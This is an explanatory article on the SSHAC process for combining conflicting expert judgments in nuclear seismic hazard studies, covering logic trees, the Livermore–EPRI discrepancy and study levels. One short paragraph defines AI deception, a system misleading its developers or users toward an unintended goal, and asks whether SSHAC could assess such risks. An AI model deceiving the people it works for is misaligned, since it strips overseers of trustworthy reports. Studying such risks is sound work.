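# The SSHAC process for expert judgment in seismic hazard, and its possible use for contested AI risks

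## Why earthquake hazard studies needed rules for expert disagreement

The SSHAC process is a set of rules for producing one documented probability distribution from a scientific study whose experts disagree. It is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, seven American specialists in earth science, engineering and decision analysis who published the rules in 1997. They wrote the rules mainly for nuclear power plants. US regulators still refer to the process when they judge estimates of earthquake shaking at reactor sites, and analysts have also applied it to volcanoes.

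Reactor designers must choose how strong an earthquake's shaking the plant will survive, but the shaking that matters most is so rare that nobody has recorded it at the site. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2012 manual, *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies*, most of a nuclear plant's seismic risk typically comes from shaking with an annual frequency between one in ten thousand and one in a million. In coastal California, earthquakes come often enough to give scientists a basic picture of the faults. The SSHAC committee's own report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), acknowledges that they lack even that along much of the eastern seaboard. An earthquake of about magnitude 7 struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. From the maps and the short earthquake catalogue,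 one competent geologist may conclude that such earthquakes are more likely at Charleston than elsewhere on the coast, and another that the next one could strike anywhere along it.

Early regulation avoided the problem by assuming a single earthquake. Analysts picked the largest credible event on a source, placed it at a set distance, computed the shaking and relied on conservative choices for safety. Nobody could tell how much safety this provided. NRC reported that when analysts later estimated how often shaking would exceed the design level at each existing plant, the median estimates varied across plants by a factor of nearly 100.

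### From earthquake sources to a hazard curve

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), which grew out of a 1968 paper by the engineer C. Allin Cornell, considers every earthquake that could affect the site. It produces a hazard curve, which plots the annual frequency of exceedance (how often per year shaking is expected to exceed a given strength) against the strength of shaking. The curve falls from left to right because strong shaking is rarer than weak shaking.

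An analyst begins by dividing the region into seismic sources. Some are faults; others are areas within which an earthquake is equally likely to start at any point. The analyst then estimates each source's recurrence rate (the number of earthquakes it produces in a year above some threshold, often magnitude 5) and its proportion of large earthquakes to small ones. Analysts usually assume the Gutenberg–Richter relation, log₁₀N = a − bM, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, a sets the overall level of activity, and b sets how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. Finally, the analyst needs a ground-motion model, an equation for the typical shaking that an earthquake of magnitude m causes at distance r and how much the shaking varies around that value.

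The hazard calculation puts these together. For a strength of shaking x, the annual frequency of exceedance is

λ(x) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∬ P(X > x | m, r) fᵢ(m) fᵢ(r | m) dr dm

where νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes on source i, the two f terms give the relative frequencies of their magnitudes and distances, and P is the chance, from the ground-motion model, that such an earthquake shakes the site harder than x.

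Suppose, as a made-up example, that one source produces an earthquake above magnitude 5 every fifty years, and that nine in ten are near magnitude 5.5 and the rest near 6.5. In the ground-motion model, a smaller one has a 1% chance of shaking the site harder than 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity), and a larger one has a 15% chance. Then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 2.4%, of the earthquakes shake the site harder than 0.2 g. At 0.02 earthquakes a year, this happens 0.00048 times a year, or about once in 2,100 years. This gives one point on the curve, and the analyst repeats the calculation for other levels of shaking to draw the rest.

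### Randomness, ignorance and the logic tree

The scatter in that calculation is aleatory variability, which is randomness in the events themselves as the chosen model describes them. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model or parameter value is right, and more knowledge could reduce it. Budnitz and colleagues distinguished the two by imagining an analyst with thousands of years of earthquake records, including recordings of the shaking at the site. Epistemic uncertainty would shrink almost to nothing, but the strongest shaking of the coming year would still be a matter of chance.

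The boundary between randomness and uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. McGuire (1994), in *Using expert opinion for assessing seismic hazard in low-seismicity areas*, pointed out that what analysts treat as randomness at one time may count as uncertainty later. Veneziano, another critic of the period, questioned whether the distinction was worth making, since he thought a decision depends only on the total of the two. The committee accepted that randomness and uncertainty do not differ in any fundamental way, but defended the distinction because it forces analysts to ask what they assumed in their model and what else they might have assumed.

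Its example came from a study of the Peach Bottom 2 reactor, in which experts gave probabilities for five pressures at which the containment building might fail. The experts had interpreted the question differently. A probability could mean either the chance that a given pressure was the true failure pressure or the fraction of occasions on which the building would fail at that pressure. After much discussion, the group judged the random variation between occasions to be small and left it out. Without that discussion, the analysts could have averaged answers to different questions.

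Each hazard calculation includes aleatory variability. To account for epistemic uncertainty, the analyst repeats the calculation many times under different assumptions, using a logic tree to lay out the runs. A logic tree is a branching diagram of alternative models and parameter values, with a weight on each branch. The small example below covers a single fault and uses invented numbers. Each path ends in an annual frequency of shaking above 0.2 g.

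- The fault is inactive (weight 0.6) → 0.00001
- The fault is active (weight 0.4)
  - Its largest possible earthquake is magnitude 6.5 (weight 0.7) → 0.0001
  - Its largest possible earthquake is magnitude 7.2 (weight 0.3) → 0.001

Multiplying the branch weights along each path gives the three paths weights of 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12. The median frequency is 0.00001. The mean is 0.6 × 0.00001 + 0.28 × 0.0001 + 0.12 × 0.001 = 0.000154, about fifteen times higher. The path with 12% of the weight contributes 78% of the mean. In a full study, each path yields a hazard curve and there may be thousands of paths, so analysts plot the mean along with percentiles, commonly the 15th, 50th and 85th. An 85th-percentile curve represents 85% confidence that the true hazard lies below it.

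### Two studies of the same power plants

In 1982 the US Geological Survey suggested in a letter that someone should assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard, according to *Issue 194*, NRC's account of the affair. Two large studies appeared by the end of the decade. NRC paid for one, in which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) computed hazard curves for 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, ran the other with the utilities that owned the plants and covered most of the same sites.

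The two organisations used their experts very differently. Livermore convened one panel on seismic sources and another on ground motion. Its staff sent the experts written questionnaires and any data they requested, then helped them one at a time by letter, by telephone and in person. Livermore held no workshops for the panels, did not encourage members to discuss their answers with each other, and published the answers without names.

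EPRI grouped its earth scientists into teams, each with at least one seismologist, one geologist and one geophysicist, and required each team to agree on a single set of interpretations. All the teams used the same database. They met in seven two-day workshops where, according to McGuire, they defended draft conclusions in front of their peers and revised them. The ground motion work was smaller in scale, and EPRI's own analysts did it by combining three models with weights.

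The teams still disagreed widely after these discussions. The Weston team covered the southeastern United States with broad source areas, while the Bechtel team drew multiple alternatives, some of them very detailed. Each team also had to estimate the probability that a given structure in the crust was active. The Rondout team's probabilities ranged from 1.0, for a deep structure in an area of high seismicity with moderate-to-large earthquakes on record and a favourable alignment to the stress in the crust, to 0.005 for a structure with none of these features. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, differences like these, along with those over ground motion, put the 15th and 85th percentile hazard curves within the EPRI study alone a factor of ten apart at typical design levels.

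Analysts could compare the two studies at 56 sites, which both ranked in roughly the same order of hazard. But Livermore's mean hazard estimates were consistently higher. The National Research Council, which convened a panel to review the committee's work, said the mean curves differed by orders of magnitude. The medians were much closer. The means differed more because Livermore's results had a longer upper tail, and the largest values dominate an average taken over several orders of magnitude, as the 12% path does in the small tree above.

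In 1986, before the EPRI results, NRC staff estimated the mean frequency of earthquake-caused core damage at Millstone 3, a reactor in Connecticut. They got 6 in a million per year using the owner's hazard curves, and 100 in a million, about seventeen times as high, using curves that Bernreuter, of Livermore, and colleagues had published in 1984.

### The search for a cause

NRC paid Livermore to find out why the two studies differed. In its 1987 inquiry, Livermore identified three causes: the studies had counted earthquakes from different minimum magnitudes, they had used different ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local site conditions. The National Research Council panel objected that this explained why the answers differed but not why competent analysts had used such different inputs. Jack Benjamin and Associates, a consulting firm, attributed the largest difference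 to other factors, the seismicity parameters and upper magnitude limits, according to a summary in DOE (1992), a US Department of Energy standard.

Livermore's ground-motion panel had five experts. One of them, identified in the reports only as AE5, made matters worse by giving answers that, according to NRC, were well outside the range of the other four.

Those answers markedly affected the mean. DOE noted that his input could dominate the upper percentiles, especially at rock sites. Reviewers also doubted his model. He had used earthquake intensity to adapt western ground-motion data to the East, and the resulting model fitted eastern recordings worse than his colleagues' models did, particularly at low frequencies.

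DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) tested the effect at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina where a few extreme curves accounted for much of Livermore's mean. By then, Livermore had drafted revised estimates with a significantly lower mean. DOE derived two corrections to the old results, one with AE5 included and one without him, and the one without him came closer to the revised mean. His model is therefore a plausible cause of the high original mean, but the comparison can't show how much it contributed, because several things had changed between the old and new estimates. The seismicity experts had narrowed their ranges, the ground-motion experts had reconsidered how much of the scatter was random, and AE5 had changed his own model. DOE expected his influence to be greater at rock sites than at Savannah River.

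Another cause was a missing correlation between the a and b values, which set the recurrence rates, in the seismicity experts' input. NRC later recounted that it and DOE had found this responsible for an important part of the difference. In an invented example, a source with a = 3 and b = 1 produces an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years and one of magnitude 6 or more every thousand. An expert might also consider a = 3.5 and b = 0.8 possible, each taken alone. If the computer draws them together, earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more become fifty times as frequent. But the source would also produce two earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more every year, twenty times the original rate, and a decent local catalogue would rule that out. To keep the smaller earthquakes at their original rate with b = 0.8, a has to drop to 2.2, and the large ones then become only two and a half times as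 frequent. A study that treats the two parameters as independent can therefore include combinations that none of its experts would defend.

### The committee and its diagnosis

NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in early 1993, chaired by Robert Budnitz. Some of those involved wanted it to settle the disagreement between the two studies. Meanwhile, further work at Livermore had traced the discrepancy to how the studies obtained the experts' inputs. Once Livermore accounted for this, according to the National Research Council panel, the gap between the means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors. Sobel (1994) published the updated figures for NRC in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*.

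The NRC wrote in 2012 that differences had remained after a 1993 Livermore follow-up, with Livermore's mean estimates still systematically higher at the annual frequencies that matter most for reactors. SSHAC wrote that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged. It decided not to search for past errors and instead wrote a method for future studies. It would consider the method successful if separate groups using it got results that overlapped within their uncertainty bands.

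The abstract of the April 1997 report gave the committee's most important conclusion, that differences between hazard results "are due to procedural rather than technical differences". A year later, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, a journal summary of the work, that the differences are "commonly" due to process. The softer wording is easier to defend. Livermore's means had come down after it went back to its own experts and paid closer attention to how they expressed uncertainty, which supports the committee's conclusion. But AE5 had also changed his model in that round, so procedure alone may not explain the fall. Some of the causes that Livermore found in 1987, such as the site correction, were ordinary technical choices. Still, a procedure that kept experts apart gave them little chance to notice that one model fitted the data badly,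 or that two parameters made no sense together.

The 1998 summary also listed what had gone wrong in earlier studies. Nobody had clear responsibility for the combined result. Experts met too little face to face, and organisers asked them to argue for a model, judge all the models and combine them, sometimes all at once. Sponsors had fixed in advance the formula for combining the answers. When someone gave an extreme answer, discussion tended to focus on the person rather than the merits of the interpretation.

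NRC has revised the guidance twice. The 2012 manual drew on about fifteen years of projects and on 2008 workshops with people who had run those projects. NUREG-2213 followed in 2018, and NRC now counts the original guidance and both revisions as the SSHAC process. After the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, US plant owners used the process to re-evaluate their seismic hazard, in NRC-reviewed studies at Level 3, the second most demanding of its four levels.

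Budnitz and his colleagues thought the method would work in other fields. In 1998 they suggested that a reader could take most of what they had written and replace earthquake hazard with "global warming" or the relation between a dose of a toxin and its effect. At the time they could point to one application outside earthquakes, an assessment of volcanic hazard at a site in Nevada.

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely two kinds of failure are. In deception, an AI system misleads its developers or users in pursuit of a goal they did not intend. In goal misgeneralization, a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Could AI researchers use the rules that seismologists adopted after the Livermore and EPRI studies to combine their differing views of these risks?

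## What the study must represent

The committee in 1997, and NRC in both revisions, set the same goal for every study, whatever its budget. The study must represent the center, body and range of the interpretations that the evidence supports. In its 2012 manual, NRC defined the center as the best estimate, or median. The body is the shape of the distribution around the center, where most of the weight lies. The range is the tails, out to the most extreme credible values.

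Geologists can estimate the largest magnitude that a fault can produce from the length of fault that might break in one earthquake. That length can be uncertain, because a bend in the fault may or may not stop a rupture, and the fault may or may not break together with its neighbour. The table gives three invented distributions for the largest magnitude of such a fault. In this example, A is the one the evidence supports.

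| Largest magnitude | Weight in A | Weight in B | Weight in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 6.8 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 7.0 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 7.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 7.5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

All three have a center of 7.0, so an engineer who saw only the best estimates could not tell them apart. Distribution B has the right range but the wrong body. It puts 88% of the weight on a single value and lowers the chance that the fault can produce magnitude 7.2 or more from 30% to 6%. Distribution C keeps that chance at 30%, but its range is too short, so a hazard calculation based on it will never include a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, which releases five to six times the energy of a 7.0.

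A study must represent the center, body and range of every uncertain input, including recurrence rates and source boundaries, as well as the correlations between inputs. If it omits the correlations, the hazard curve can be wrong even when the distribution for each input is sensible, as happened with the a and b values at Livermore.

### From a community's views to defensible interpretations

In 1997, Budnitz and colleagues defined the study's target as the interpretations that the "larger informed technical community" would hold if it conducted the study itself. They considered an expert informed if he or she had the project's data and had taken part in its discussions. Few people outside a project could meet that definition, so the target was hypothetical. Evaluators (the experts who assess all the models impartially) had to estimate what their colleagues would conclude after going through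 the same process. In the most demanding studies, the committee wanted two distributions from each evaluator, one for the evaluator's own view and one for the community's.

Fifteen years later, the NRC called this intention admirable but found that people often ignored the word "informed" or took it to mean "expert". Some came to see a SSHAC study as a survey of the profession. The committee had given them some reason to, by describing an expert panel as a sample of the expert community and the person who combines the judgments as that community's "pollster".

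NRC therefore changed the target to the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations", and renamed the committee's "community distribution" the "integrated distribution". It presented both changes as clarifications of what the committee had meant. A study team must still consider all the relevant data, models and methods that the wider community has proposed. It then builds its distribution from those it can defend, and may add models of its own.

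The new wording changed the target from people's beliefs to the strength of arguments. Suppose that eight of ten seismologists put a fault's largest magnitude at 7.0 because a respected old study did, while the other two have dug trenches across the fault and found signs of bigger earthquakes. An evaluator using the 1997 target has to guess how many of the eight would change their minds after seeing the trenches, whereas one using the 2012 target has to judge what the trenches show. NRC still left some room for headcounts. In the same manual, it suggested that analysts running smaller studies talk to specialists, partly to find out how much support each hypothesis has, and said that these conversations help in setting weights.

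The newer phrase has since entered the American standard for assessing earthquake risk at nuclear plants. According to a table of NRC staff positions hosted by Sandia National Laboratories, the standard requires a site-specific hazard analysis that represents the center, body and range of the technically defensible interpretations. The staff complained that the requirement was too vaguely worded because it based the frequency of shaking on an analysis, when that frequency is a fact of nature and only its calculation depends on the analysis.

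### Polls, consensus and averages

NRC gave two reasons why a SSHAC study is not a poll. The experts work within a structured process and have access to all the data, unlike survey respondents. They must also supply judgments backed by a line of reasoning from evidence to claim, whereas an opinion needs no such reasoning. Classical expert elicitation, which draws probabilities out of experts through careful questioning, is closer to a SSHAC study than a poll is. But classical elicitation assumes that the experts arrive already able to answer, as NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) points out, whereas the SSHAC process assumes that they will learn from each other and revise their answers.

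A trial of the committee's method suggests how much an early poll might mislead. Savy and colleagues ran the trial for two nuclear plant sites in the southeastern United States and reported it in 2002. By NRC's account, the experts started with fairly different maps of the region's earthquake sources. They discussed whether their interpretations really differed and merged those that didn't. They ended with one map that included everyone's views, with some uncertainty. NRC wrote that the range of views had narrowed without any coercion. But the range would also have narrowed if some experts had given way, and it's impossible to tell from the final map whether they did.

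Budnitz and colleagues thought that no single interpretation of a complex question in earth science was likely to be correct, so the committee asked for the legitimate range of interpretations and the relative credibility of each. Experts have to agree on this distribution, but the committee did not expect them to agree on one answer. A geologist who believes that a fault cannot exceed magnitude 7.0 can therefore accept distribution A, with its 10% weight on 7.5, as a fair account of the evidence. NRC expects every member of a Level 3 team to be able to defend the whole distribution by the end of the study, and if one of them can't, the team has to keep discussing it.

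An average of opinions is a poor substitute because it hides the disagreement. Budnitz and colleagues gave the example of an event whose yearly rate is either one in a hundred, with probability 0.4, or one in a thousand, with probability 0.6. Over a century, the chance of no event is about 37% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower. The weighted average is 69%, which neither interpretation implies. The committee advised analysts to report both possibilities with their probabilities, especially when the uncertainty is large. Averaging the experts' whole distributions would preserve the spread. But with equal weights, a badly supported interpretation counts as much as a sound one, and any interpretation that nobody brought to the study is left out.

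### Leaving models out

In 2018, NRC told teams to include only defensible models and parameter values in the logic tree and to remove any interpretation they find not credible. A team must not make its range look complete by including every model anyone has proposed and giving a weight of 1% or 2% to the ones it thinks are wrong.

NRC gave three reasons not to put token weights on discredited models. Token weights defeat the purpose of evaluating the models. They also make the calculation needlessly complex, because ten extra two-way choices, if independent, multiply the number of paths through a logic tree by 1,024. And they can distort the hazard in ways that nobody intended. Suppose the defensible models put the yearly frequency of some damaging level of shaking at 0.0001, and a discredited model puts it at 0.01. With a 2% weight on the discredited model, the mean is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02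 × 0.01 = 0.000298, about three times the frequency from the defensible models alone.

A team may still put a small weight, such as 2%, on an interpretation that it considers unlikely but can't refute. In the finished tree, readers can't distinguish this branch from a token one without the team's reasoning. NRC therefore requires a written technical justification for the weight on each included model and for the exclusion of any model that the technical community has proposed.

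In the preface to the 1997 report by Budnitz and colleagues, its sponsors said they expected the integrator to give less weight to an outlying interpretation if it persisted. Under the stricter 2018 guidance, a team must first decide whether the interpretation belongs in the logic tree at all. At Livermore, the team would have had to decide whether to keep AE5's outlying ground-motion model and explain the decision in writing.

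### Distributions that are too narrow

If a team removes models too readily, its distribution will be too narrow. NRC warned that distributions may tend to be too narrow anyway because people underestimate how much they don't know, which it called overconfidence. Another cause is anchoring, which means starting from a number and adjusting it too little when new information arrives. An expert who starts from an earlier study's magnitude of 7.0 may move only 0.1 or 0.2 in either direction when the evidence warrants 0.5.

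Anchors can also come from outside the science. A sponsor may already have chosen a reactor design that regulators have approved for a certain strength of shaking. According to NRC, the experts may then be tempted to shape their model so that the hazard stays below that level, so they should not see the numerical results while they are building it. For early calculations, NRC suggested dividing the shaking values by those of a reference case, which lets the experts see which inputs matter without learning whether the site's hazard is high or low.

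A team that considers only published models can also end up with too narrow a range, since those models may not cover all the possibilities. One way to avoid this is to build the range around a new model, as a study for the Canadian utility BC Hydro did. The study needed to predict shaking from subduction earthquakes, which occur where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. As NRC described, the team judged the existing equations inadequate, developed a new one, and added branches on either side of it to represent the uncertainty.

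The guidance on overcoming bias is less convincing. NRC wrote that, according to studies, the most effective remedy is to tell experts about their biases and encourage them to resist them. It did not cite the studies, and it conceded that its account of bias was simplified and probably not up to date. More concretely, it advised the team's leader to keep probing the limits of each expert's range. The leader might ask what would have to be true for the fault in the table to produce a magnitude 7.7 earthquake. If the expert can describe a plausible rupture, the team has grounds to add a branch. Adding one only to look cautious would bring back the token weights.

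### Who decides what is defensible

In 2018, NRC said that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the center, body and range, and that the study would be unnecessary if such a test existed. The target is what experts could defend with the evidence they had at the time, and NRC calls a study "a snapshot in time". Thousands of years of recordings could reveal the true hazard at a site, but they would not help much in checking whether the study met that target.

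Confirmation therefore depends on whether the team followed the process and on a certificate from a peer review panel, which follows the study throughout. In practice, a small group decides what is defensible. In a Level 3 study, this group is the Technical Integration team, the evaluators who build the distribution. They hear each model's supporters defend it under questioning, then keep or reject the model. The panel judges whether the team's reasons are adequate. NRC also wants the written record to be clear enough for regulators and other readers to confirm the panel's main conclusions.

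The standard is partly circular because the team and the panel make both judgments. An interpretation counts as defensible if they accept the argument for it, and the study succeeds if they agree that it contains the defensible interpretations. Outsiders can find gaps in the written reasoning, but the process may never reveal an assumption that the team and the panel share and nobody thinks to question.

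The National Research Council panel that reviewed the committee's work in 1997 approved of separating the experts' roles. But it was not sure, according to the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, that experts could assess the view of the whole informed community on every relevant issue. A geologist who maps faults may have little idea what ground-motion specialists would conclude from data they haven't yet seen.

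The later guidance contains a reply, although NRC did not present it as one. NRC changed the target in 2012, so experts no longer had to predict their colleagues' hypothetical views. It also argued that the choice of experts is not critical, because any group of open-minded experts who have a strong technical background and keep the wider community's views in mind should in theory arrive at the same center, body and range.

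The new target resolves much of the panel's doubt, since an argument is easier to examine than the future opinions of absent people. The claim about suitable groups is harder to accept. Testing this prediction would require paying for two independent studies of the same site. The claim also depends on what counts as "suitable". Two groups could be equally competent and open-minded but have different standards of evidence, such as how far to trust a computer simulation where there are no recordings. They might then exclude different models, and each group could give a careful written justification.

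### What a branch weight means

Each model in the tree needs a weight, which experts may interpret as the probability that its branch is correct or as a score for how good the model is.

Budnitz and colleagues mostly treated weights as probabilities. On this reading, a weight of 0.4 on "the fault is active" means a 40% chance that it is. The branches must then exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Yes-or-no questions meet this condition easily. Branches for the largest magnitude can also meet it if each value stands for an interval and the intervals leave no gaps. If a team leaves out a possibility that deserves 10%, the remaining weights still add up to 1 when they should add up to 0.9.

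Ground-motion models fit this reading badly. They are all simplifications, and nobody expects any of them to be exactly right, so it is unclear what a 40% probability for one of them would mean. Budnitz and colleagues also allowed that, under certain assumptions, weights could express the relative forecasting accuracy of approximate models. Such a weight is closer to a score for merit, because no model has to be true and several can be good at once.

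Scoring each model on its merit ignores overlap between models. Suppose three models are equally good, but two are near-copies fitted to the same recordings. The near-copies give a yearly frequency of 0.001 for some level of shaking, and the third gives 0.0001. If each model gets a third of the weight, the mean is 0.0007. If the team instead asks which of the two approaches is closer to the truth and considers them equally likely, the near-copies share half the weight and the mean falls to 0.00055. A team that uses merit scores therefore has to check how far its models duplicate each other, or the hazard estimate will depend on how many versions of an idea people have published.

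One way to avoid the problem is to put the probabilities on a model's error. Budnitz and colleagues described a correction factor D, defined by

actual value = D × value the model predicts

A team might give D a 25% chance of being 0.5, a 50% chance of being 1 and a 25% chance of being 2. These can be genuine probabilities even though the model is only approximate, because its systematic error has a single true size and the team can use as many values of D as it needs to cover the possibilities. EPRI used such a factor for part of the uncertainty in a 1993 ground-motion model, and the BC Hydro team's single equation with branches around it is similar. The committee also mentioned a proposal by Morris (1971) and Winkler (1993) to treat the models' outputs as evidence and combine them using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. An analyst would then not need the probability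 that a model is acceptable. But the committee said the method was difficult to carry out and that nobody had yet used it in a risk assessment.

The committee also accepted that experts sometimes find fixed numerical weights artificial, and suggested that the integrator could then be "weighing" the interpretations rather than "weighting" them. But the weights must be probabilities for an 85th-percentile hazard curve to express 85% confidence that the true hazard lies below it. If they are merit scores, the curve shows only that models with 85% of the total score give a lower hazard.

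## Assigning the roles and running the workshops

A sponsor can study a site's earthquake hazard with half a dozen people or with several dozen. SSHAC allowed for this in 1997 by defining four levels of study, and the NRC gave working rules for all four in 2018. Every level has the same goal, but the levels differ in how many people take part, how much they argue face to face and how closely reviewers watch them.

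| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | About two | A small team | Two teams (earthquake sources and ground motion), each of five or more | Five to ten separate experts on each subject, or four to six small teams |
| Contact with outside experts | Little or none | One at a time, by phone, email or meeting | Together, in at least three workshops | Together, in at least three workshops |
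| Peer review | About two reviewers, who comment at several stages | Two or more, who also see preliminary results | Four to seven, who attend the workshops | Four to seven, who attend the workshops |
| Cost | Lowest | Somewhat above Level 1 | Far above Level 2 | Somewhat above Level 3 |
| Duration | Shortest | Slightly longer than Level 1 | Far longer than Level 2 | Similar to Level 3, or longer |

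Even a Level 1 study needs defined roles, an impartial evaluation of the evidence, a model that includes its own uncertainty, full documentation, and peer review throughout. The NRC objects to calling every hazard study that falls short of the higher levels "Level 1". It believes that many existing studies, if not most, would not qualify at any level.

A Level 1 team reads the literature and runs sensitivity calculations, varying an input to see how much the hazard changes. A Level 2 team also contacts outside experts and goes through preliminary hazard results with its reviewers before it finalises the model. It writes up each conversation with an expert, who confirms in writing that the record is accurate. Organisers have learned to pay these experts, because paid experts are more likely to stay engaged until they have checked the record.

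The NRC commissioned a Level 2 study on site response, which is how the soil and rock beneath a site alter the shaking. In *Documentation Report for SSHAC Level 2*, Rodriguez-Marek and Ake tried the process at two example sites. At both, the uncertainty about site response was at least as large as the uncertainty about earthquake sources and ground motion.

### The step from Level 2 to Level 3

Time, effort and cost rise most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 team can telephone the supporters of rival models one by one, but a Level 3 team has to bring them together in workshops. Each workshop lasts three to five days, typically with 25 to 50 people. The organisers need a contract with each participant and dates that suit them all. NRC also suggests at least four formal working meetings for the evaluators, usually of three to five days each. With three workshops and four working meetings,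 an evaluator who attends every session spends 21 to 35 days in meetings, not counting time for reading and writing.

In return, the sponsor gets more of what NRC calls regulatory assurance, which is confidence that the team properly considered the field's data, models and methods and captured the center, body and range. Nobody measures this confidence, but the reason to expect more of it is that weak arguments and missing evidence are more likely to come out when rival experts question each other in front of reviewers. NRC also expects the results of a Level 3 study to stay valid for longer, although a surprising earthquake or a newly discovered fault could reopen any study. A Level 3 study does not guarantee that the regulator will accept the results.

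NRC compares the costs of the four levels in words but gives no dollar figures. Dates give a rough idea of how long a study takes. USGS (2009) listed a Level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States as in progress, and NRC published it in 2012, so it took more than two years. NRC asked reactor owners for new hazard estimates in 2012, and the owners of Diablo Canyon in California and Palo Verde in Arizona completed Level 3 studies of the earthquake sources for those plants in 2015.

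A sponsor can extend a Level 2 study with parts of Level 3, such as a workshop or a reviewer who sits in on the team's meetings. *A streamlined approach for the seismic hazard assessment* (Aldama Bustos, 2018) describes a hybrid of this kind that analysts used for the new nuclear plant at Hinkley Point in England, and recommends it as a cost-effective choice where a regulator needs a high level of assurance.

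### One shared tree or several separate ones

The evaluators on a Level 3 team argue among themselves until they can all defend a single logic tree. In a Level 4 study, each evaluator or small group builds a separate tree. A technical facilitator-integrator questions each of them privately and then combines the trees, by default with equal weights.

Level 4 takes more of the facilitator's time. NRC allows two to three days for a meeting with each expert, so one round with five to ten experts takes 10 to 30 days. A Level 3 team covers the same material in one meeting of three to five days. The combined logic tree can also become enormous. PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of Swiss nuclear plant sites, ended with 10²⁶ possible paths.

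NRC nevertheless treats Levels 3 and 4 as equal in regulatory assurance because they share the same essential steps, sequence of workshops and kind of review panel. It sees them as two ways of organising one process. Following the same procedure does not show that both levels would produce the same hazard curve for a given site. A Level 4 report also includes each expert's own account of his or her model, so a reader can see how far the experts still differ, whereas a Level 3 report presents only what the team agreed on.

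Because Levels 3 and 4 have equal standing, sponsors see little reason to take on the extra burden of Level 4, and Level 3 has become the usual choice for nuclear plants. By 2018, every operating nuclear plant in the United States had a Level 3 study to rely on.

### How a sponsor chooses a level

There is no formula for choosing a level. In 1997 the committee suggested considering how much an issue affects the final hazard, how complex and uncertain it is, and how strongly specialists disagree about it, along with regulatory concern, public perception and available resources. In 2018 NRC illustrated the choice with two easy cases. The sponsor of an ordinary building that nobody is worried about will value a cheap, quick study, while the sponsor of a new nuclear plant that faces heavy public scrutiny and sits in an area of complicated geology will probably want higher assurance.

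A harder case is a plant in a country with little regulation, an anxious public, large scientific uncertainty and very little time. The sponsor has to weigh finishing early against the risk of public opposition or of failing to get approval.

The sponsor chooses the study's level and also pays for the study, which gives it a reason to choose too low a level. USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, a review of the first decade of practice, recommended that sponsors choose the level together with the regulator. NRC endorsed the idea and warned that a low level for a safety-critical plant would probably lengthen the regulatory review and give the sponsor more to prove.

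### What each person may do

At the start, the sponsor specifies what the study must deliver, usually sets the schedule, and appoints a project manager. After that it may change the deliverables or schedule and answer questions, but may not otherwise intervene. Its staff normally attend the workshops as observers. All communication between the sponsor, the technical teams and the review panel goes through the project manager, who does not need to know seismology and leaves technical questions to others.

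A resource expert presents data impartially, explaining how they were collected, how precise they are and what their limits are. Resource experts may also describe a model or method, but they may not recommend it. A proponent expert recommends a model or method, either their own or someone else's, and has to disclose its assumptions and weaknesses and defend it under questioning. Proponents don't help decide how much weight it receives. Both kinds of expert usually attend only one or two workshops.

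Evaluators stay for the whole project. They question the visiting experts, test models against observations where they can, build the distribution and write down their reasons. Each Level 3 team has a leader who is also an evaluator. The leader runs the workshops and makes sure that every member has all the data and can defend the finished model. The Level 4 facilitator has most of the same duties but is not an evaluator. If the answer to one expert's question would help the others, the facilitator has to share it with all of them.

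Regulators help choose the study level and may watch the workshops. They stay out of the technical discussion but can comment or ask questions in a set period at the end of each day. After the study, they can accept it, accept it with exceptions or reject it. According to the NRC, rejection of a properly conducted study is highly unlikely and would need strong reasons.

### Why proponents do not set weights

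The SSHAC process separates the roles of arguing for models, judging them and combining them, which earlier studies had sometimes given to the same people. Suppose that three of a team's five members have each published a version of one model and the other two have published a rival. If everyone backs their own work, the models get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which depend on who was on the team rather than on the evidence. Even an honest scientist may favour a familiar model, and NRC lists having written a model as one cause of this bias.

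Excluding everyone who has ever published a model would leave few qualified evaluators, so NRC lets an evaluator become a proponent at a set point in a workshop. Everyone in the room must know about the switch, and the evaluator must then return to being impartial. According to NRC, this has worked well. Some of these evaluators volunteered the weaknesses of their own models, and some proposed that the team not use those models.

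An evaluator who cannot switch back may have to leave. The team leader must first raise the problem with any member who lacks the necessary knowledge, does not do the work or repeatedly takes sides. If the member will not or cannot change, the leader arranges their removal. NRC advises organisers to give candidates written selection criteria when they join, because these later provide grounds for removing them.

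All of these grounds concern competence and conduct, not whether an expert's answer is unusual. AE5, the Livermore ground-motion expert whose answers lay far outside the range of the other four, could therefore have stayed on a Level 3 team if he had been willing to judge his own model by the same standards as the rest.

### The plan and the database

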